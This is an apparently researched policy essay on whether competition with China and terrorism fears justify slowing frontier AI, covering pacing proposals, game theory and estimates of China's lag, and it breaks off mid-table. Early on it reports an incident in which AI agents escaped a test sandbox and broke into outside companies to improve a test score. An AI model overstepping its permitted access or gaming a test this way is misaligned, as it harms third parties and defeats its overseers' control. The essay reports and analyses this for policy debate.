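# Whether international competition and fears of terrorist misuse justify slowing frontier AI development

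## What the dispute is about and what slowing would mean

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building their successors. A handful of American companies lead that work, followed by Chinese companies. People in and around the field have argued for years about whether to slow it deliberately, and two fears recur in the debate. One is that a rival state, which in the American debate is China, will gain dangerous capabilities. The other is that terrorists or lone attackers will use such capabilities to kill or destroy. Both fears have been used to argue for and against slowing down.

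In September 2026 the argument reached the heads of the companies. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers must improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that work on the risks has time to keep up. He said explicitly that this does not mean halting training.

His plan has three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as the finished model. Anthropic committed itself to this step without waiting for anyone else.
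2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this needs government help, since competitors who agree to hold back may break antitrust law.
3. **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies seek agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes four levels of ambition here, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons up to a full pause.

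Two developments had changed Amodei's mind. The first was that AI systems were doing more and more of the work of building the next AI systems, a process called recursive self-improvement, and he thought this had sharply sped up progress since the summer. The second was the Hugging Face incident, which OpenAI disclosed in July. OpenAI's own software agents had escaped a locked test environment and broken into outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to score better on a cybersecurity test. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

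Neither of these is one of the two fears. Both concern AI systems that escape their developers' control. Amodei does list cyberattacks and bioterrorism among the risks of AI, but they are not what he says convinced him to slow down, and China comes into the essay mainly as a limit on how far slowing can go. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, summarises that limit: democracies can slow only by the amount of the lead that American companies hold over projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party. If the lead were eight months, American companies could give up at most eight months between them before a Chinese project drew level. (Estimates of the real figure vary a good deal.)

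Amodei also wants to widen the lead. According to The Indian Express, he backs tighter controls on exports of advanced chips to China, stronger protection against theft of models, and measures against unauthorised distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. The New Indian Express objects that this asks the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. The two are compatible in principle, because a country can slow down without its lead shrinking if its rival slows by as much. But the plan then depends heavily on the export controls working.

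Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, agreed the same day in a post quoted in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026), and promised evaluators the same access. President Trump rejected the idea and Chinese state media attacked it (Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). Other critics distrusted Anthropic's motives. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) pointed out that the company was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and asked why anyone should let the industry police itself. This conflict of interest is a good reason to want outside enforcement, but it doesn't settle whether slowing is a good idea.

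### The earlier calls

Amodei took his title from an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", that more than 1,200 employees of frontier companies had signed in July 2026. Despite its title, the letter asked only that Washington back joint work with other countries on "technical and governance tools" for controlling the speed of automated AI development, according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes these as tools for slowing down if that ever became necessary. Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, perhaps partly because someone can support it while believing that it is too early to slow down.

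The best-known earlier call went further. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from technology, published a letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Amodei thinks this made little sense at the time, because nobody could say how to use the extra months. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world and were not capable of serious deception or cyberattacks, so there was little dangerous behaviour to study. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways researchers can learn from, and he believes an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk.

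This is a reasonable point about alignment research, the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers intend, but it applies less to other uses of the time. Governments could have spent 2023 working out how to inspect data centres or strengthening defences against engineered disease, and neither task required a misbehaving model. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, had already complained that people who worried about AI tended to dismiss the idea of slowing it before thinking about it. She listed technologies that societies have held back out of caution despite their apparent value, including nuclear energy, human cloning and much medical research.

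### Four measures applied to one model

Grace counts many things as slowing, from a fall in general funding to a halt on particular lines of research. The debate since has mostly concerned four measures, and people often run them together:

- A **pause** is a temporary halt to training models beyond some level of capability.
- **Pacing** is slowing without stopping, so that safety work and outside checks can keep up.
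- A **release delay** holds a finished model back from general use while development continues.
- An **access restriction** limits who may use a model, or which of its capabilities they may use.

Suppose a developer plans to train a model, M, that will be very good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Training will run from January through March, and the developer will make M available to the public at the start of May. From April, the developer's engineers will also use M to help design a successor, N, which they will start training in July.

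| Measure | M's training ends | The public can use M from | N's training starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | End of March | Start of May | July |
| Six-month pause from January | End of September | Start of November | The following January |
| Pacing: six-week later start, then 90 days before M may help build N | Mid-May | Mid-June | Mid-November |
| Four-month release delay | End of March | Start of September | July |
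| Access restriction | End of March | Start of May, but only approved users get the hacking abilities | July |

Only the pause and the pacing rule delay N, so only they slow the frontier. The date for N under pacing assumes that work on N cannot proceed without M. In practice, engineers would carry on with older models and lose less time. The release delay and the access restriction limit what outsiders can do with M without slowing the developer. An attacker who would have rented M over the internet has to wait or find another tool. But a spy could bypass both measures by stealing the trained model from the developer's computers as early as April.

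Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, outlined a law for frontier companies. For an initial 60 to 90 days, a developer could not use a much more capable new model to advance the next ones, except for safety work, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Anthropic immediately adopted a weaker version, with a 14-day wait. It also delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei called these steps experiments and did not commit to them permanently. Six researchers from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, had been working inside Anthropic since mid-October, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained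 that companies were giving evaluators less access than employees get.

Pacing differs less from a pause than Amodei's language suggests. His proposed law would also let a regulator block the training of models above certain capability thresholds until safety measures had improved to match. If that took a year, the developer would have paused for a year. Unlike the pause proposed in the 2023 letter, which had a minimum length, this one would end once safety measures had improved enough.

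Amodei still rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, its benefits are large, and he believes developers can build it safely. Mowshowitz pointed out that the first reason applies only to a pause that China does not join, and wanted Amodei to say whether he would favour one that included everybody. Some politicians want to go further than any of the four measures. Common Dreams reported in *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control.

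### Two fears with different objects

In August 2026, Willison (2026) noted Amodei's warnings about both authoritarian governments with stronger models than America's and people misusing models for cyber or biological attacks. These two fears differ in almost every way that matters for policy, even though both are about dangerous AI in the wrong hands.

The rival is a state, and people fear it wants power over other states. Amodei warns that Chinese projects could "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones. A government that wants power normally also wants to survive and keep its cities and trade, so it is open to deterrence, which means persuading someone not to act by threatening harm that outweighs the gain.

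Terrorists and lone attackers are non-state actors, meaning they act without a government's direction. The fear is of people whose aim is the killing itself. Threats work badly against attackers who expect to die or groups with no territory to lose, and even worse when nobody can tell who carried out the attack. The main options left are to keep such people from getting the means to attack or to make their attacks fail. Some cases fall between state and non-state, since some states sponsor armed groups and some armed groups govern territory.

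Slowing frontier development would also affect the two dangers differently. The danger from a rival depends mostly on its position relative to everyone else, while the danger of misuse depends on the absolute level of capability an attacker can reach, whoever built it. If American and Chinese developers both slowed by a year, the balance between them would stay roughly the same, but a lone attacker would have to wait longer, perhaps about a year, to rent or download a given capability. A slowdown by the United States alone would reduce its lead and delay attackers only until someone else released a comparable model.

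Each fear can also support opposite conclusions. People usually treat a strong rival as a reason to hurry, or at least to guard the lead. Anthropic published two scenarios for 2028 along these lines. In one, America defends its advantage in computing power and democracies set the rules for AI. In the other, America fails to act and Chinese firms catch up. Yet in the same post, Anthropic complains that Chinese developers distil American models. If those developers advance largely by copying, each new American model helps them too, and slowing down would leave them less to copy. Amodei wants to prevent the copying and keep the lead. Whether that works better than giving Chinese developers less to copy depends on how much of China's progress comes from copying and how well anyone can prevent it.

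On misuse, the disagreement is over whether delay would help defenders. Altman said after the Hugging Face incident that developers might have to pace themselves so that society has time to "harden" against new capabilities, as Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). On this view, software companies need months to repair the flaws a model like M can find, and delay would give them that time. Amodei's second essay could support the opposite view. He expects AI systems to be among the best tools for defending against malicious use. If he is right, delaying M would also hold back defenders who would have used it to find the flaws first. Whether delay helps depends largely on whether defenders are short of time or capable tools. The answer may well differ between software, which a company can sometimes patch overnight, and vaccines, which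 take far longer to test and make.

### What it would take to justify a slowdown

A fear can be well founded and still fail to justify slowing anything. For that, a slowdown has to pass three tests.

Slowing must reduce the harm feared. Delaying an attack by a year achieves little unless somebody uses that year. Amodei responded to the 2023 letter by asking what would be done with the extra time, and the same question applies to every later proposal, including his own.

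The reduction must outweigh the harms of slowing. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and he mentions that his father died of an illness that became curable a few years later. Anyone who shares that expectation must count the people who would die during a delay. Any loss of the lead is also a harm, even when the purpose of slowing is to stop terrorists, because a measure that eases one fear can make the other worse.

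Slowing must also do better than the alternatives. In June 2026, three months before he called for a slower pace, Amodei asked for mandatory testing and government power to block dangerous models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Other options include export controls, better security against theft and restrictions on access. Governments can combine these measures with a slowdown, but then its benefit is only the protection it adds to theirs.

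The results will depend on how much slowing someone proposes. A six-week postponement might pass all three tests that a two-year pause fails. Grace warned against treating any nonzero force as unlimited, so that a delay that cannot last forever counts as no delay. People on the other side do the same when they treat six lost weeks as the whole lead.

Loss of control is a separate reason for slowing, and for Amodei it was the decisive one. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* connects this risk to self-improvement, because mistakes in how people secure and monitor systems matter much more if those systems can build their own successors. Someone who finds the danger large enough may favour slowing even if neither China nor terrorism gives any reason to. The danger affects the arguments about China and terrorism only where it changes how those fears weigh against the drawbacks of slowing, most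 clearly in a race with a careless rival. Amodei expects Chinese projects to run alignment risks that American companies are trying to prevent. If he is right, an American slowdown that lets such a project take the lead could make loss of control more likely.

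## The argument that a rival would overtake whoever slows

The usual American objection to slowing AI is that China would carry on and take the lead. The argument has four premises:

1. The rival will not slow down.
2. Whoever slows alone loses the lead.
3. Being behind brings grave harm.
4. That harm is greater than the harm slowing would prevent.

If all four premises are true, no country should slow down on its own. They don't rule out countries slowing down together, though anyone sure of the first premise will not expect that to happen.

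President Trump made this argument briefly on 13 September 2026, the day after Amodei's essay appeared. He told reporters in Ireland that America was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI, wins", according to WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). He also said that winning would help address the technology's risks, Associated Press reported in *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson focused on the second premise and warned that America would lose the race if Congress rushed to regulate.

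Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who manages the relationship with China on AI, has made most of this argument. "We can't pause on AI. China won't pause," he said (NDTV Profit, *Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI*). On 8 September he said that if China pulled away on AI, "nothing else would matter", including America's large defence budget (Bloomberg, *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*). In June he had called China getting ahead the biggest risk in AI (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). He ranked it above safety problems and job losses, according to a Chinese account of the same speech (观察者网, 2026, *美财长大放厥词*). He added that China was willing to discuss AI only because America was ahead. If he is right, the lead is useful even to people who want an agreement.

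Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth stated the fourth premise most plainly. He ordered AI into a range of military systems and said that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) quote him in *The AI Race Isn’t Real* to disagree with him. They also quote Vice President Vance's fear that a pause could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I."

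The administration makes exceptions to the fourth premise. In October, Bessent was asked about executives who feared losing control of their models, and he said they should slow down (Brown, 2026, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*). David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council of science advisers, had already told Altman and Amodei to "go ahead" and slow down if their unreleased models were scary enough. Perhaps both men assumed that other American companies would hold the lead in the meantime. Even so, both accepted that a sufficiently dangerous model is a reason to slow down, which is hard to reconcile with the view that nothing else matters once China is ahead.

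The second premise is a matter of degree, since a six-week delay uses up only part of an eight-month lead. It also depends on the type of measure. A release delay does little to reduce a developer's research lead, but the developer can still lose customers. Leavy (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* that one way to win is to own the open-weight model on which everyone else builds. Anyone can download, run and alter the trained parameters of such a model. He writes that China already leads in this area, since users downloaded the Chinese model Qwen three billion times in six months. He thinks Amodei's plan would make an American rival to Qwen impossible, because nobody can recall a model that anyone can download.

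Johnson's warning was about regulation, which need not slow development much. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) disputes the belief that the national security benefit of each extra month of speed outweighs any risk that oversight could reduce, and argues that well-designed rules often don't hinder innovation at all. Much of the research he relies on concerns environmental rules, and one review he cites found that their effects on competitiveness were generally small. AI may be different, but this is a fair answer to someone who opposes testing and reporting rules because of competition with China. It doesn't help anyone who wants rules in order to slow development.

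### The same fear as a reason to slow

Someone can fear China as much as opponents of a slowdown do and still argue for slowing down, on the grounds that the leader's work helps its rival make progress, racing makes both sides cut back on safety, and each side's speed alarms the other.

**Drafting** covers all the ways a follower gains from the leader's work, including distillation, published ideas, cheaper data and theft. Arbel and Tokson give several examples. Google published the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model to reason at length before answering. OpenAI said little about its methods, but the release showed competitors that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later. Arbel and Tokson also cite Anthropic's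 finding that three Chinese developers had run more than 16 million exchanges with its models through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. According to Bloomberg, American security agencies made a similar accusation in September 2026 against Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and others.

Bessent accepts this evidence. According to Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*, he told a House committee that "distil" was a polite scientific word for "steal" and that he wanted to keep advanced chips out of other countries' hands. So, like Amodei, he sees copying as a reason to guard the lead, whereas Arbel and Tokson see it as a reason not to bother racing.

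Drafting alone doesn't settle which of them is right. Suppose half of China's progress came from copying. If American companies stopped, Chinese developers would still advance at half their old speed and would eventually overtake them. Drafting means American companies would lose less of their lead by slowing, but they would lose none of it only if Chinese developers could hardly advance without a leader to copy. The o1 example also concerns a model that OpenAI had released. Rivals would learn less from a model kept private, unless a spy stole it, so the example supports delaying releases at least as well as it supports slowing development.

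Hegseth's statement is evidence for the claim about safety, since he names imperfect alignment as a risk worth taking for speed. Arbel and Tokson argue that a race either pressures developers to skip precautions or gives them an excuse to do so. They also expect people in a race to hand more decisions to AI systems, because the systems are faster. They see this beginning in Russia's war with Ukraine, where both armies use drones that can pick out and destroy targets without a human's explicit permission.

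The claim about alarm rests on what international relations scholars call the **security dilemma**, in which one state takes a step to defend itself, another sees a threat and responds, and both end up less safe. According to NDTV Profit, Victor Gao, vice-president of a Chinese think tank, said in a speech that China would never let any country achieve AI dominance and that this was why it was pushing so hard. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that a Chinese participant at a meeting in Shanghai complained that the White House's AI Action Plan, which opens with a race for global dominance, had made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. Neither person speaks for the Chinese government. Gao's remark can also support Bessent, because it suggests that China will not slow while America is ahead. We can't tell from his speech what China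 would do if America stopped seeking dominance.

Nonzero's *Fear not the Chinese bots* argues that a country can damage itself without being overtaken, by adopting AI faster than its society can absorb it while a more cautious rival watches and learns. The author finds this more plausible than a Chinese conquest of America. But the harms he describes, such as armies of political bots and sudden unemployment, come from widely used models, so they are reasons to slow the spread of AI and only indirectly reasons to slow frontier development.

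### When slowing is the better bet

Suppose America and China can each either slow or race, which gives four possible outcomes. Both sides of the argument make claims about these outcomes, and a little game theory shows where they disagree. The table gives illustrative values of each outcome to America, where higher is better.

| | China slows | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **America slows** | R = 10 | S = 0 |
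| **America races** | T = 8 | P = 3 |

With these numbers, America does best by matching China. If China slows, America gets 10 by slowing and 8 by racing. If China races, America gets 3 by racing and 0 by slowing. If China's values follow the same pattern, this is a **stag hunt**, named after a story by Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if they all work together, but each can catch a rabbit alone. They all prefer the stag, but a hunter who doubts the others will go after a rabbit instead.

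If T rises to 12, America would most like to race while China slows. Racing is then better for America whatever China does. If the same is true for China, both race and each gets 3, when each could have had 10 if both had slowed. This is a **prisoner's dilemma**, named after a story in which two suspects each do best by betraying the other, although both would be better off if neither did.

Babic and Wong (2026), in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, describe AI competition as a stag hunt. They argue that one country's use of an AI model doesn't stop another from using it, so there is no single prize to fight over. That is true of most commercial uses but much less true of military power, where one side's gain is often the other's loss. Whether R is greater than T depends mainly on what people fear. Someone worried about losing control of AI will want both countries to slow,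 since racing alone still brings that danger. But someone who thinks America could safely gain a **decisive advantage**, a technological superiority large enough to let one state impose its will on all others, may well prefer to race alone.

In a stag hunt the choice turns on trust. Let p be the chance that China slows. America can then expect pR + (1 − p)S from slowing and pT + (1 − p)P from racing. If R exceeds T and P exceeds S, slowing is better when

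p > (P − S) / ((P − S) + (R − T)).

P − S is what America loses by slowing alone, and R − T is what it gains by slowing when China also slows. With the numbers in the table, the threshold is 3 / (3 + 2) = 0.6, so America should slow if it thinks China is more than 60% likely to do so. If T is 12 and S is 0, no value of p is high enough to justify slowing.

The decision depends heavily on S, the value of slowing while China races, and S depends on what China would do with a lead. If China would mostly use it to sell better software, S might be 2, and the threshold would fall to one third. If China would use it to attack or subjugate America, S might be −20, and America would have to be more than 92% sure that China would also slow before slowing itself. S also stays close to P when a country with a long lead delays only briefly, because it is still ahead afterwards. Bessent's third premise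 therefore matters a great deal. Two people can agree about how likely China is to slow and still disagree about the right policy, because they expect China to use a lead differently.

If Bessent is right that "China won't pause", p is zero, and America should race if P is even slightly better than S, however good it would be for both to slow. America should slow only if a two-sided race is so dangerous that P falls below S. That case resembles the game of chicken that Babic and Wong describe, in which two teenagers drive towards a cliff and the first to swerve loses. A driver who is certain that the other won't swerve should swerve. But the comparison fails if China racing alone would be as likely to cause a catastrophe as a two-sided race, since that would lower S as well.

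The formula also assumes that China's choice doesn't depend on America's, but it might. Suppose China would certainly race if America did, but might slow if America slowed first. Racing would then be worth 3 and, with S at 0, slowing would be worth 10 times the chance that China followed. America should therefore slow if that chance was above 30%. The threshold is the same when T is 12, because America can't end up racing alone. So slowing can be the better choice even in a prisoner's dilemma, if the rival is likely enough to slow in response. That is a substantial condition, but it doesn't require China to slow regardless of what America does.

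### Why a close race is dangerous

The table treats racing as a single choice, but a developer can race with more or less care. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), modelled how much care competing teams would take.

In their model, several teams race to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 to 1. Precautions take time, so a team's score is its capability minus s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability equal to the winner's s. Otherwise there is a disaster, which every team values at 0. A team that wins safely gets 1, and a team that sees another win safely gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

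Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by d. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by choosing safety below s − d, so its expected payoff from winning is at most just under s − d. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is s(1 − e). The follower therefore does better by cutting safety to win whenever s is greater than d/e. The leader knows this, so the most safety it can choose without being overtaken is d/e, or 1 if d/e is greater than 1.

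If the lead is 0.3 and each team thinks the other's victory would be as bad as a disaster (e = 1), the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70%. With the same lead but half the enmity, safety rises to 0.6 and the chance of disaster falls to 40%. At an enmity of 0.3 or less, the leader takes every precaution. So a longer lead makes the race safer, as Amodei hopes, but so does being less afraid of the other side winning. In the model's terms, a politician who tells the public that nothing matters if China wins is raising enmity.

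Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that extra teams can increase the danger, especially when taking risks affects the result more than skill does. They were more surprised to find that information about capabilities makes things worse. In a race between two teams with maximum enmity and capabilities anywhere between 0 and 1, if neither team knows any capability, even its own, both choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. If both teams know both capabilities, the average lead is one third, and the chance of disaster averages two thirds. The risk is higher because teams that know they are nearly level cut safety almost to nothing.

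This isn't an argument against inspections, because inspectors would check whether teams were keeping a safety agreement. The teams in the model learn how capable their rivals are, but they cannot make such an agreement or check that the others are keeping it.

The model also leaves out the follower's ability to learn from the leader, attacks on a rival that is about to win, and terrorists who could get hold of what the teams build. Most importantly, it assumes that the race has an end, after which the winner has everything. Critics of the race argument deny that AI development works this way.

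### Whether AI is a race at all

In *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, an essay on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander argues that the races for electricity, cars and computers made some inventors rich but hardly changed the balance of power between countries. Every developed country now has all three. Nuclear weapons were different because a country either has them or doesn't. Alexander thinks AI is more like the stealth bomber, because a country two years behind has somewhat worse AI.

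He allows one exception, which is an AI that could improve itself extremely fast. A country six months behind might then find its rival centuries ahead. But he thinks nobody could keep such a system under control, because there would be no time to correct its faults between one version and the next. He therefore accuses his opponents of inconsistency. In his view, being a little behind is no disaster if AI is an ordinary technology, and if it's extraordinary enough for a few months to decide everything, alignment is the first thing to worry about.

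Arbel and Tokson reach a similar conclusion for different reasons. They write that military competition in AI, unlike a race, has no finish line, so America could not win in any lasting sense without conquering China or permanently disabling it. They doubt that self-improvement would change this, because new technologies usually bring diminishing returns and because chips and electricity would still limit growth. They admit that leads in stealth aircraft and in the machines that print the most advanced chips have lasted for decades. But those leads depend on factories and on manufacturing skill that is hard to write down, while AI ideas spread through papers and departing employees. Frontier AI also needs enormous numbers of those advanced chips, however, so America's lead in computing power could last longer than its lead in ideas.

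The best reply accepts that the race has no finish line. In *AI Race*, Prasad and Welch distinguish a definite race, such as a marathon, from an indefinite one, in which nobody ever wins for good but falling behind at any point is dangerous. Two hikers running from a bear are in an indefinite race, since the slower one gets eaten. Britain and Germany were in one before the First World War, when each feared being weaker at sea even for a short time. Prasad and Welch worry that if China were level with America but its leaders expected that not to last, they might attack Taiwan while they could.

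This answers the claim that a race must have a finish, and it explains how a temporary lead could do permanent damage. But it doesn't clearly support a bigger American lead. Prasad and Welch illustrate the now-or-never pressure with Chinese Nationalists who in 1937 expected Japan to grow stronger every year, and with Japan in 1941, which expected to depend more and more on America. Both expected their positions to get worse, and an America that pulled steadily away from China could put China in the same position. The naval race doesn't clearly support a bigger lead either. Britain's HMS *Dreadnought* outclassed every other battleship in 1906, including Britain's own, which gave Germany a chance to compete on more even terms, and the race did not prevent the war.

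Alexander's argument also leaves out a case between ordinary progress and an overnight explosion. AI could speed up over a year or two, fast enough for a lead of several months to matter a great deal but slowly enough for people to test and correct each version. The race argument is strongest in this case, which is roughly what Amodei expects from recursive self-improvement. But an extra month of safety work might also be worth most here, so more is at stake on both sides of the fourth premise.

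### Who benefits from the argument

Critics often reply that the China threat is a sales pitch, and Transformer has collected examples. Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate in 2018, during a privacy scandal, that strict rules on technologies such as facial recognition would make America fall behind Chinese competitors. Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" to build artificial general intelligence, which roughly means AI as capable as people at all kinds of tasks. He said OpenAI needed billions of dollars of public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was just a pitch. In 2024, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website claiming that a Californian bill on safety testing would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentions China more than 30 times in its advice to the Trump administration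 on AI policy, to support everything from faster data centre construction to looser copyright rules.

This is good evidence that companies find the argument useful, but not that the argument is false. Its four premises are about what China will do and what would follow, which don't depend on the speaker's motives. A firm that sells locks has an interest in warning people about burglars, but the warning may still be true. Transformer itself allows that some people who make the argument are sincere.

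Those who favor slowing down have commercial interests too, so rejecting claims because of such motives would rule out almost every view on both sides. Sacks told Altman and Amodei to stop pretending that their motives for slowing down were purely altruistic, because they face huge lawsuits if their products enable a truly damaging cyberattack. Bessent has accused the large developers of wanting to control their own regulation. Karpf believes Amodei is sincere but complains that every part of his plan would benefit Anthropic. Transformer discloses that its main funder has close links with Anthropic. Altman, who once cited China when asking for money, said in September 2026 that no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness, according to Associated Press' *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails* (2026).

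A speaker's motives matter when listeners have to take the speaker's word. Altman's claim about a Manhattan Project concerned a secret programme, and the officials were right to want evidence for it. The same is true when a company describes how dangerous its unreleased models are. But outsiders can test Chinese models and measure how far behind they are without trusting anyone in Silicon Valley.

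## How far the United States could slow before China caught up

Amodei would let democracies slow down by no more than the length of their lead. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

### Measuring the lead

Epoch scores models on an index that combines many tests. For each day, it takes the best Chinese model released so far and measures how long it has been since the best American model scored no higher, counting scores within a point of each other as equal. In December 2025, no Chinese model had yet outscored OpenAI's o3, released in April, so the gap was about eight months.

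Measured this way, the gap grows by a day every day until a Chinese developer releases a better model, and then it drops, so a headline written just after a drop can mislead. In July 2026, after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) argued that China had shown it could close the gap quickly, even if American developers pulled ahead again. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that by November the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 on an index run by the firm Artificial Analysis, while the best American model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 65. The firm had changed its tests since July, which explains a little of the difference.

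Estimates of China's lag depend heavily on the choice of tests. Håvard Tveit Ihle, of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, found Chinese models four to six months behind on tests with published questions, but eight to ten months behind on tests with secret ones. He suspects that Chinese developers train their models to do well on the published tests, possibly without meaning to. Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* reported that an American government study found a similar gap. Other estimates are lower. Britain's AI Security Institute put leading Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind, according to NDTV. Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, put the gap at 4.4 months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. But Mozilla compared open models with closed ones, which isn't quite the same as comparing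 Chinese models with American ones.

Epoch also dates models by their public release, which probably understates the US lead. Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their most capable models to themselves for months, while Chinese developers tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, adds two months to the lead for this in its analysis of late 2026, though that figure is the author's personal estimate. This extra lead matters for slowing because developers can use an unreleased model to build the next one.

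All these figures estimate how long ago the United States reached China's present level. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 distinguishes this from how long China will take to reach America's present level. Anyone deciding whether to slow down needs to know the latter, which is harder to estimate. It could be longer than seven months if Chinese developers would have less to copy, or shorter if progress is speeding up.

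### Where the 13 months come from

ChinaTalk tried to work out what would happen to Chinese AI if America slowed down. Its author concluded that slowing is more compatible with keeping the lead than many people think, and that America could therefore regulate without waiting for an agreement with China. Much of the argument rests on an estimate of how far behind China would be if it couldn't distil American models, which comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank.

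IFP's method has three steps:

1. **Count the compute.** The leading American developers have about 16 times as much as the Chinese ones, including what the Chinese developers rent abroad.
2. **Turn it into time.** Judging by how capabilities have risen with compute in the past, an advantage of 16 times should give a lead of about 13 months.
3. **Subtract what distillation recovers.** IFP puts this at about 6.5 months, which leaves a lead of 6.5 months.

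The result is reassuringly close to Epoch's seven months, but this doesn't show that distillation accounts for the whole difference, because any other help that Chinese developers get would also shrink the gap. ChinaTalk's author suspects that drafting as a whole is worth more than 6.5 months, partly because followers can buy the same training data and practice environments far more cheaply a few months later. But he also thinks the true lead is about nine months, which would leave only four for drafting to explain if compute alone gives 13. He can be right about both only if the lead without drafting is more than 15 months.

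The third step has the weakest evidence. IFP relied partly on experiments in which DeepSeek trained smaller models on the outputs of its R1 model, a technique called distillation. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) shows how hard these experiments are to interpret. Distillation gave a severalfold saving in initial training compute on a science test, but a saving of several orders of magnitude on a mathematics test. Companies care about much more than these two tests, and a model trained to copy answers may do badly elsewhere. Epoch tentatively concluded that distillation narrows a tenfold compute gap severalfold but probably doesn't close it.

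The count of China's compute is uncertain too, since nobody keeps public records of smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimated that smugglers had brought China the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million of Nvidia's H100 chips by the end of 2025. That range is wide relative to China's entire supply, which ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts at about 2.8 million H100s, including rented chips.

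Chinese developers have found ways to save compute, and a shortage of chips gives them a reason to look. These savings may explain how they have kept up, but Epoch doubts that they innovate faster than developers with ten times the compute, who can run more experiments and pay more for researchers. American companies can also copy efficient methods that Chinese developers publish.

### What a cut in compute would cost

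IFP's figures allow a rough estimate of how much lead the United States would lose by slowing. A 16-fold advantage is four doublings, and 13 months of lead divided by four is 3.25 months per doubling. If American developers halved their compute while China's stayed the same, they would lose one doubling, or about 3.25 months.

This calculation makes the simplifying assumption that every doubling of compute is worth the same number of months. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*, an account of the same research, supports this by comparing distillation to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. That is two doublings, which at 3.25 months each come to 6.5 months, exactly what IFP says distillation recovers. But Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* converts compute into time differently, equating a tenfold advantage with one to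 two years, or 3.6 to 7.2 months per doubling.

How much of its lead the United States would lose by slowing also depends on whether distillation recovers less time as the gap shrinks. The table shows the lead in months if distillation always recovers 6.5 months, and if it always recovers half the lead that compute would give.

| American compute | Advantage over China | Lead without distillation | Distillation recovers 6.5 months | Distillation recovers half |
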